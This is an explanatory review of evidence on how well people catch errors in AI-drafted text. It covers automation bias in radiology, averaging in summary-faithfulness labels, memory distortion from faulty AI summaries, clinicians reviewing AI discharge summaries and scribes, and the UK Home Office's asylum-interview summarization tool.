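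*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false, such as a harmless widening where a vessel branches off. In these cases, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the false finding was marked on the scan. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

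The most experienced readers were never misled in the aneurysm study but were misled about half the time in the mammography study. With 30 readings per group, the aneurysm study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested false findings, which experts are well placed to reject. A false finding points to one spot, and a reader who has seen many normal variants can look there and dismiss it. Reviewers can likewise check an unsupported addition in a draft, but an omission gives them no specific passage to check, so we shouldn't expect expertise to help as much with omissions.

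Written advice can mislead people too. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice from a language model. But people do not always defer. In a randomized trial that Sánchez also reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, only two points higher than physicians without it, although the model alone scored 92%. A reviewer with the same habits would reject correct statements as well as accept wrong ones, and could add errors to a draft that had none.

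Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and spotting a growth on a video has little in common with reading a chart. Still, a doctor who no longer writes summaries gets less practice at deciding what belongs in one, which reviewers must be able to do to find omissions.

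Many people reasonably suspect that fluent wording makes false statements more convincing, but Sánchez notes that the evidence does not test this directly.

### Giving one verdict on many statements

A doctor who signs a discharge summary approves dozens of statements at once, whereas grading a mammogram takes one decision. By a strict standard, a single false statement makes the whole summary wrong. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) investigates whether people apply that standard or approve a summary when most of it is right.

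They used benchmarks, which are collections of summaries for testing software, each labeled as faithful to its source or not. The labels cover whole summaries, so the researchers had five language models judge every sentence separately, with 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. They then combined the sentence scores in two ways. The minimum is the lowest score in the summary, so one bad sentence brings it down to 0. The mean is the share of sentences that are right. A summary with two good sentences and one bad one has

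minimum(1, 1, 0) = 0 and mean(1, 1, 0) ≈ 0.67

If people apply the strict rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean. If they go by general impression, their labels should follow the mean at least as closely as the minimum.

The comparison is necessary because a strict reader's labels would follow the mean closely too. Suppose that a summary has m sentences, that each is right with probability s independently of the others, and that the models judge every sentence correctly. The labels of a strict reader then correlate perfectly with the minimum, and their squared correlation with the mean is

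m·sᵐ⁻¹ / (1 + s + s² + … + sᵐ⁻¹)

With three sentences and s at 0.9, the correlation with the mean is about 0.95. A high correlation with the mean is therefore not evidence about the reader. The only useful information is which of the two correlations is larger.

Mistakes by the models alone could reverse that order. One false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the mean, so if the models made enough mistakes, the mean would do better even if every reader were strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the models could make on each benchmark before this happened, then checked the models against their own reading of 100 summaries. All five models stayed under the limit, but in one case the margin was thin, with an error rate of 28.6% against a limit of 32.2% on a benchmark that yielded only 28 usable sentences for the check.

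On two of the four benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the mean matched the labels better than the minimum for all five models. For the largest model, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean matched better for three of the five models, mostly by small margins. The researchers simulated readers to see how much averaging could be present when the margin is small. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal even when 40% of the labels followed the averaging rule, so the mixed results don't show whether the people who labeled those summaries were averaging.

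HaluEval is also weaker evidence than its 20,000 examples suggest. It took its accurate summaries from highlights published by news sites and used ChatGPT to write the inaccurate ones. The labels therefore mostly record where a summary came from, and are little evidence of how a person judges a summary with nine good sentences and one bad one.

The manual audit is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences as unsupported. They reread up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

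| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences that the audit confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Across the four benchmarks, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were real errors despite their favorable labels. The researchers did the audit themselves, but the page they worked from did not show the labels or the models' scores.

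People may also average within a sentence. In two further datasets, human labelers had judged whole sentences, and the researchers split each sentence into claims, about five on average. The mean of the claim scores again matched the labels better than the minimum did, for every model on both datasets. But with five claims per sentence, a model that is wrong about one claim in ten would raise at least one false alarm in 41% of error-free sentences, so model errors probably explain some of this result. Of 20 flagged sentences that the researchers reread, nine contained an error. One cited Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. Another described a city as providing land for housing when the source contained only a recommendation to approve it.

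These are the errors that matter in a legal or medical text, and they sat inside sentences that were otherwise right. However, labelers had to choose between two boxes, and some may have tolerated a small error because neither box fitted. A reviewer who can fix a wrong number doesn't have that reason to let it pass. Averaging is more likely to affect reviewers who read to the end, form an impression and sign, which is the easiest way to work when the system requires only one signature at the end.

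### Remembering what the draft got wrong

Draft One relies on the officer's memory to catch mistakes. Stanley objected that reading the draft can change that memory, and experimental evidence now supports this.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a 25-second animated video of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the video that named either the sign they had seen or the other one. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. Of the 360 people who started, 331 finished both parts, and 328 remained in the analysis after attention checks.

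Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. With roughly 160 people in the misled group, 44.8% is too close to 50% to tell apart from guessing, although SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post with a detailed account of the study, calls it "worse than a coin toss". Participants answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, which is better evidence that the misleading summary had displaced their memory of the sign.

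The 39-point gap overstates the harm done by the inaccurate summary, because people who had forgotten the sign could learn the right answer from the accurate one. A group that read nothing about the sign would probably have scored in between.

The researchers also planted the error by editing ChatGPT's text to name the wrong sign, so the experiment isolates the effect of such an error but does not measure how often it occurs. In a separate part of the study, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe the two videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The memory experiment tested only a substituted detail, so it does not show whether reading a summary that omits the collision makes a witness less sure that it happened.

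Telling people that a machine wrote a misleading summary did not protect them. Accuracy was 46.3% when the summary was labelled as AI-written and 43.4% when it was labelled as human-written, according to Khusainov (2026), *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* ("Faulty AI summaries can distort memories of events"). With only about 80 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a ten-point benefit. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

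Explicit warnings have a poor record too. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. A message designed to lower trust in AI-generated information did so, but the article still influenced people's reasoning about as much as it did without the message. A disclaimer had no effect, while correcting the misinformation helped. The experiments measured reasoning, not memory, but they suggest that general distrust of a source doesn't protect readers as well as knowing which statement is wrong.

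People can also misjudge how skeptical they are. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. The AI summary was more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. A reviewer who sincerely distrusts AI output may still be influenced by it.

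An officer who signs a report certifies that it accurately represents what they remember. If the draft has changed that memory, the officer can sign honestly and be wrong, and will probably repeat the error with confidence in court. Fradella and White (2026) note in *AI is writing police reports* that AI-drafted reports can contain errors even after officers review them.

It is uncertain how much of the effect would carry over to real police work. An officer usually cares more about an arrest than an online volunteer cares about a cartoon car, and often reads the draft within hours. Timing seems to matter. Loftus, Miller and Burns ran the original version of this experiment in 1978, using slides of an accident and the same two signs. They found that false information did more harm just before the memory test than right after the event. A report drafted the same evening might therefore do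 less damage than one drafted two days later, or one that the officer rereads on the morning of the trial.

The volunteers in the car study also had no instruction to look for errors. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking for errors makes a difference. Its 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired memory and changed how people saw the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. Actively monitoring the report for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely reduced both effects. In a conference abstract on the same safeguards, the team more cautiously called the protection "partial".

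This is the most encouraging result for review, because reviewers are supposed to monitor for errors. But the participants had read about the incident rather than lived through it, and the experimenters made sure they monitored for errors. An officer who skims the draft at the end of a shift and removes a sentence about squirrels is more like the people who only read the summary.

### Finding errors when there are few to find

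Airport screeners search for weapons, which very few bags contain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, reproduced this in a laboratory by asking people to find tools in cluttered images and varying how many images contained one. The last column of the table below is calculated from the first two.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | All images in which someone missed a tool |
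|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The share of tools that people missed was more than four times as high when tools were rare. When people find nothing in nearly every search, they learn to give up sooner, and they want more evidence before they report a find.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses happen because people get into a rhythm of pressing "no" and press it by mistake when a target appears. In their study, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, most of the effect disappeared when participants could take back their last answer. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with harder images, including X-rays of luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. A doctor who can reopen a draft before signing may therefore still miss rare errors.

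Skilled professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic over several months, so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read only those 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

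This gap should make readers wary of detection rates from experiments in general. Researchers need many errors to measure how often reviewers miss them, so they include more than reviewers would normally see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read a set in which half the cases were cancers, to study how prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found cancer in five or six women per thousand. A study that plants an error in every second discharge summary is likely to overstate how many errors reviewers catch in the same way.

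*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) provides some evidence from text. Participants processed 300 emails in simulated office work, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. However, recognizing a suspicious email involves searching one text for warning signs, not comparing two texts to find a dose that differs.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) reports nearly the opposite. As clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. Rarity apparently made them stricter when the category was vague. This is speculation, but if both results hold for drafts, reviewers of very good software would miss a larger share of the wrong doses while objecting to more of the phrasing. The review log would still look impressive because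 it would contain many edits.

A better model could lower the detection rate in three ways: it makes errors rarer, gives reviewers more reason to trust the software, and changes the mix of errors. The change in mix can lower the rate even if reviewers work just as hard. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, or 60% of an even mix. If a new model removes most of the easy errors, so that they make up only a tenth of those left, the same reviewers catch 36%.

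Fewer errors can reach the recipient even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the table above, the share of all images with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3% even as people got worse at finding tools. Suppose again that reviewers catch 60% of errors. If a new model halves the share of faulty drafts, more faulty texts will get through only if the detection rate drops below 20%. If the new model cuts the share by more than 60%, releasing its drafts unreviewed would be safer than the old arrangement, at least if the remaining errors are no more harmful. Better drafts are worth having even if they make reviewers less attentive, although review then adds less protection.

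The psychological part of this argument is still an extrapolation when applied to machine-written summaries. To test it, researchers would have to give reviewers the same errors in the same documents, vary only the number of clean drafts between errors, and see whether reviewers caught fewer errors as that number rose. None of the experiments above did this with reviewers checking a draft against its source.

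## What clinicians catch and miss in medical drafts

In a children's emergency department, researchers counted the errors that doctors removed from machine-written discharge summaries and the errors that remained when they signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, posted in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to one of two workflows. In one, staff assembled the discharge document from standard templates. In the other, a language model on the hospital's own computers drafted the text, and a doctor reviewed and signed it. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with machine drafts.

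Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had written out wrongly (27%).

Families can't read clinical shorthand, so software has to expand abbreviations, many of which have several meanings. "BS", for example, can stand for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar. Suppose a doctor listens to a child's chest and notes "BS normal", and the draft says "blood sugar normal". The sentence is fluent and medically ordinary, but the parents would be reading about a test that nobody did. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the abbreviation in the original note and remember what it meant.

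Across both kinds of error, the doctors caught 24 of 44 (55%). Wrong expansions made up half of the errors in the drafts but 16 of the 20 that remained after sign-off. Those 20 errors affected at most 34% of the signed documents, and fewer if any document contained more than one.

### What 22 errors can show

Because the counts are so small, the catch rates of 82% for the additions and 27% for the abbreviations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 61% to 93% for the additions and from about 13% to 48% for the abbreviations, so a hospital shouldn't plan on either rate. The difference between the rates is more certain. If doctors were equally good at catching both kinds of error, a gap this wide would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

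That calculation treats the 44 errors as independent, which they probably weren't. A model tends to expand the same abbreviation the same way, so the 22 wrong expansions may come from a handful of abbreviations, and one hurried doctor may have signed several of them. Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the two groups of children comparable, but both error counts come from the same 58 drafts.

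Doctors may also have noticed some of the 16 remaining abbreviation expansions and left them alone. For example, "NAD" can mean "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress", and a busy doctor might reasonably not care which one the draft used.

None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records counted as seriously consequential, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the rule of three, when researchers find zero cases among n records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For the 58 records with machine drafts, that upper limit is about 5%, or two to three serious errors a day in a department that sends 50 children home daily. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 records without a serious error.

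Families' understanding was about the same in both groups (difference −0.01, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). But the researchers measured whether families' understanding agreed with the record, so a parent who repeated an error from it, such as an incorrect "blood sugar normal", would count as having understood correctly.

The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's health long term. The analysis is also missing 36 of the 153 children, nearly a quarter, which could distort the comparison between the two workflows but matters less for the counts of errors in the drafts.

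### Editing a draft that is already good

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors' editing affects the quality of a draft. Six emergency physicians at a large hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for those cases in a different order. The drafts came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on 592 of the hospital's cases. Three other emergency physicians scored the manual notes, raw drafts and edited notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

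| Average score | Manual note | Raw draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes did better than the manual ones on every measure. Compared with the unedited drafts, they were more concise and equally useful, but less complete and less correct. Shortening a note naturally makes it somewhat less complete. The lower correctness score is more surprising, because doctors review drafts mainly to correct them.

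That drop is doubtful because it was only 0.07 points, on the measure where the raters agreed least. Raters also saw each raw draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, so they could have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first scoring of a case, the edited notes were still more concise than the raw drafts, but no other difference was statistically significant. Physicians spent a median of 32 seconds per note and did not make the drafts measurably more correct, but the results don't show that they spoiled good drafts.

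The physicians seem to have spent much of that time on length and style. On a 0-to-1 scale of shared wording, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes the same physicians had earlier written for the same patients. One of the six physicians rewrote far more than the others, with a score of 0.54 against the draft.

Editing made the draft notes more useful when emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, but less useful when they had consulted a specialist. Emergency physicians may be poorer judges of which specialist details a later reader will need, but this is a guess about a subgroup of a small study.

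The team also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found one unsupported addition and six omissions. The addition was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. This was a single error, and all six had written up the same patient themselves that day, which limits the comparison with the similar rate of 82% in the pediatric trial.

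The omissions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues looked in the physicians' manual notes for the items missing from the drafts and found that 21 of 36 notes lacked them too. They take this as a sign that the items weren't important. That may be right, but doctors can also share a habit of leaving out important information. In the other 15 manual notes, the physician had thought the item worth including. The audit compared omissions only with the manual notes and didn't check whether those physicians restored the item when they edited the draft, which would have been a good test of how well reviewers notice omissions.

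The possibility that editing introduces errors deserves a place in the arithmetic. Suppose a draft contains e errors on average, reviewers catch a share d of them, and editing introduces a new errors per text. The average signed text then contains

e(1 − d) + a

errors, and review reduces the total only if a is smaller than d·e. With one unsupported addition in 50 drafts and a detection rate of five in six, d·e is 1/60. If editing put a new false statement into more than one note in 60, the signed notes would contain more false statements than the drafts did. A reviewer of very good drafts therefore has to be careful about what they change as well as about what they leave.

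Song and colleagues used hand-picked cases in a simulated record system, so the physicians worked without interruptions or waiting patients. The company PHI Digital Healthcare supplied the drafts, helped fund the study and paid fees to one author.

### Dictated notes, from recording to signature

Doctors were signing machine-written text long before language models could summarize a chart. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

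The notes had 7.4 errors per 100 words when they came from the software, 0.4 after the transcriptionist reviewed them and 0.3 after the doctor signed them. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. The share of notes with at least one such error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's review and to 7.8% after the doctor signed.

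Transcriptionists accounted for most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41 (91%), and doctors then reduced it from 41 to 21 (49%). *For the record*, a 2026 review of recording software in medicine and dentistry, cites the whole fall as the effect of human review, in a passage on editing and approval by clinicians. AI scribes usually send their drafts straight to the doctor, so 49% is the more relevant figure for them. It could be too low, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. It is also a net figure, since doctors may have added a few errors while removing others.

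The researchers counted errors by kind, including trivial ones, and the counts differ clearly between the two reviewers. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Kind of error | Software's draft | After transcriptionist | After signature | Fall at transcriptionist | Fall at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 96% | 18% |
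| Unclear speech misheard | 1,489 | 99 | 58 | 93% | 41% |
| Nonsense | 574 | 31 | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| Wrong numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 | 94% | 17% |

Transcriptionists removed almost the same share of every kind of error. They work through the recording in order, so a missing word is about as easy for them to notice as a garbled one. Doctors were best at catching nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" in place of "follow up in 3 to 5 days", which anyone can spot without the recording. They were worst at catching wrong numbers and added words. Many were also relying on fading memories. They signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the corrected text came back, and one after 146 days.

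Doctors may have read some parts more carefully than others. Errors in drug names and doses fell from 15 in the drafts to 6 in the signed notes, while errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18 and those in examination findings stayed at 15. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a doctor with time to check only one part of a note would sensibly choose the drugs.

Even so, one of the worst errors in the study concerned a drug. A doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN for pain", meaning only when the patient needs it. The software dropped "PRN", which left a sentence that still read as a normal prescription. The transcriptionist didn't restore the term, and the doctor signed a note that called for an opioid every four hours around the clock.

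Two trained research annotators each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, although they had an accurate transcript and finding errors was their only task. Most errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words. The published error counts are probably somewhat low because of such misses, and a reviewer with half a minute per note is unlikely to do better than the annotators.

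### Notes from recorded consultations

AI scribes transcribe speech and summarize it, so their drafts can contain misheard words as well as invented or missing facts. Most research on these tools examines what doctors change in the drafts, which is easier to study than what they miss.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with the finished text of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results don't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. The 713 edited passages most often involved tests, procedures and other orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) or medication (27.3%). One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Others removed symptoms that nothing in the consultation supported.

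Clinicians changed abbreviations in only 4.5% of the edited passages, and some of those edits were matters of taste, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm". The low figure could mean that scribes seldom get abbreviations wrong, or that they often do and doctors sign them anyway, as most did in the pediatric trial. Finding out which requires comparing the signed notes with the recordings.

The Irvine clinicians, who had led the consultations themselves, also added details. They changed "cramping" to "cramping at night" and added that a patient lived with a spouse. An addition does not always correct an omission, because the doctor may have thought afterwards of something that never came up in the conversation.

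Asking doctors to report errors has a similar weakness, because they can report only the errors they notice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other faults. Such ratings provide little information about the errors the physicians would have missed and signed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies.

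Doctors like to tell each other about the errors that are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a Dutch-language cardiology clinic reports that its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. Such stories may give doctors the impression that a scribe's mistakes are obvious.

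Some errors are very hard for doctors to spot because they heard the same mistake that the software recorded. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 into the note and the other 12. They carried over 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 errors that distorted the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 that distorted the doctor's.

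Doctors know what they said, so they could notice when a note distorts their own words. But a doctor who needs an interpreter usually cannot tell when the interpreter has changed what the patient said. If the patient mentions trouble hearing and the interpreter leaves it out, it will be missing from both the doctor's memory and the draft. The experiment tested software and had no reviewers, but a reviewer who didn't speak the patient's language probably could not have caught these errors. Someone who speaks it would have to listen to the recording.

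### Small edits and serious errors

Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors edit, but light editing doesn't necessarily mean a draft is safe. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain a cancer panel's recommendations in plain German, and seven oncologists marked the errors in 50 of these texts. The oncologists typically rated the effort of correcting a text as low, yet 15 of the 50 texts contained at least one error that could harm a patient.

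The model wrote half of the texts from instructions alone and half with expert-written examples to imitate. The examples improved most of the automatic quality scores, which partly measure resemblance to expert writing. But 10 of the 25 texts written with examples contained a critical error, compared with 5 of the 25 written without them. With so few texts, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the examples made the drafts resemble expert writing more closely but also made them less safe, and a reviewer who judges by style would have been more willing to sign them.

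The London trial of GPT-4o mini shows a similar mismatch, with 26.2% of the AI summaries scoring 3 or higher for potential harm. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors who didn't know who had written each summary approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. If the harm scores cover the same summaries, at least 18% of the AI summaries were potentially harmful but needed only minor changes in a doctor's opinion. This is possible because a minor edit, such as changing 80 mg to 40 mg, can correct a potentially harmful error. The trial still favors the AI drafts over the clinicians' summaries, but it doesn't show that a doctor who approves a draft has found its errors.

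### Which errors get through

Doctors removed 82% of unsupported additions in the pediatric trial but only 18% of added words in the dictation study, probably because the additions differed in size. A language model often adds a whole claim, such as the use of a splint, and a doctor who treated the patient knows there was no splint. Speech software may add a single "no" to "there is distal biliary obstruction", which reverses the finding but leaves a sentence that looks as normal as the original.

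Substitutions also differ in how easily doctors catch them. Doctors notice plant care in a list of drugs, but they left 10 of 12 wrong numbers in dictated notes and 16 of 22 wrong expansions in the children's summaries. In these studies, detection seems to depend less on the type of error than on whether the wrong text would surprise someone who knows the patient and isn't looking at the source.

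Omissions rarely surprise reviewers, and the evidence on them is the weakest. Missing words fell by 24% when doctors signed dictated notes, but many of the missing words were minor and their absence made no difference. A missing fact, such as the heart patient's warning about ibuprofen, could be easier to notice because it matters more, or harder because it leaves no gap in a sentence. Neither the pediatric trial's two error counts nor the Korean audit shows which is true.

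Omissions also make up a larger share of errors now than in the GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues checked. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries, of which two contained a hallucination and 25 contained an omission.

If each of those faulty summaries has one error, and doctors catch 82% of hallucinations and 24% of omissions, about 19 of the 27 errors per 100 summaries would remain after review, nearly all of them omissions. The 24% figure is a rough stand-in taken from the catch rate for missing words. Catching half of the omissions would remove six or seven more errors per 100 summaries, while catching every hallucination would remove less than one.

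## What reviewers catch and miss in courts, government offices and newsrooms

The evidence from courts, government offices and newsrooms comes mostly from incidents that became public and organizations' checks of their own tools. It shows that errors get past reviewers, but not how often. The most detailed record concerns the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, which uses software to summarize asylum interviews.

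### Asylum interviews in the UK

People who claim asylum in the UK explain in an interview why they can't safely go home, and a caseworker decides whether they may stay. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes trials of two tools meant to speed up this work. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search finds and summarizes official information about the person's country. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, says in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

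The Home Office tested the interview summaries in 2024, in two offices that were available to take part. Over two eight-week rounds, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group without it logged 95. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The true share of faulty summaries was probably higher, because the 9% includes only those the specialists noticed. If they caught 80% of the faulty summaries, for example, about 11% of all summaries would have been faulty.

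The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample from each group and upheld a similar share of both, and none of the faults they cited were related to the tool. This is weak evidence because the groups were small. Even if assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases and upheld about 80%, the trial would have had only an even chance of detecting a drop of nine percentage points. Caseworkers also never saw the summaries that the specialists had removed, so the trial didn't test the effect of giving them every summary.

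Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first round, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the suspension of both tools, also cites the finding that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries. That figure presumably comes from the same survey, which would make it six people.

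### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the summarizing tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In the written answer *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that the department regularly checks interviews and decisions, and that it was setting up ways to collect feedback. He did not mention checking each summary before use, so the rollout seems to have dropped the pre-release review that had removed the worst summaries in the pilot.

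Between April and July, specialists checked a sample of 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review. Of 56 summaries sent there, 30 failed the second review.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, April to July 2026 |
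|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | A sample of 203 |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28% for the first review and 11% to 20% for the second. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners call both results significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. But the grounds for failing changed. An accurate summary can fail the newer test if the specialist doesn't find it useful, so some of the difference may come from the marking.

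The newer test also seems less strict about omissions. Specialists score each summary for relevance, which includes whether it leaves out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. This somewhat overstates the difference between the tests, because a specialist could fail a summary as not useful if it omits the main reason for the claim. However, a summary that leaves out one of several arrests could still pass.

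Open Rights Group objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries in four months, which comes from the number of cases the Home Office handles. The department hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, and it may not have produced one for every case. The percentage hardly affects how well the error rate can be estimated, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. But checking a sample protects almost none of the people whose summaries aren't in it.

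Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received about 1,500 bad ones. Illingworth reasonably declines to treat the seven reports as evidence of quality, because people seldom use voluntary reporting channels. The reports also don't measure how many bad summaries caseworkers notice, because a caseworker who notices one can ignore it and go back to the transcript without reporting it.

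### What the caseworker and the claimant can check

Caseworkers have the transcript, so they can check any statement in the summary. In the pilot, however, the summary didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker who doubted one might have to search 50 pages for its source. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the software simple, and some caseworkers said the omission was why they saved little time.

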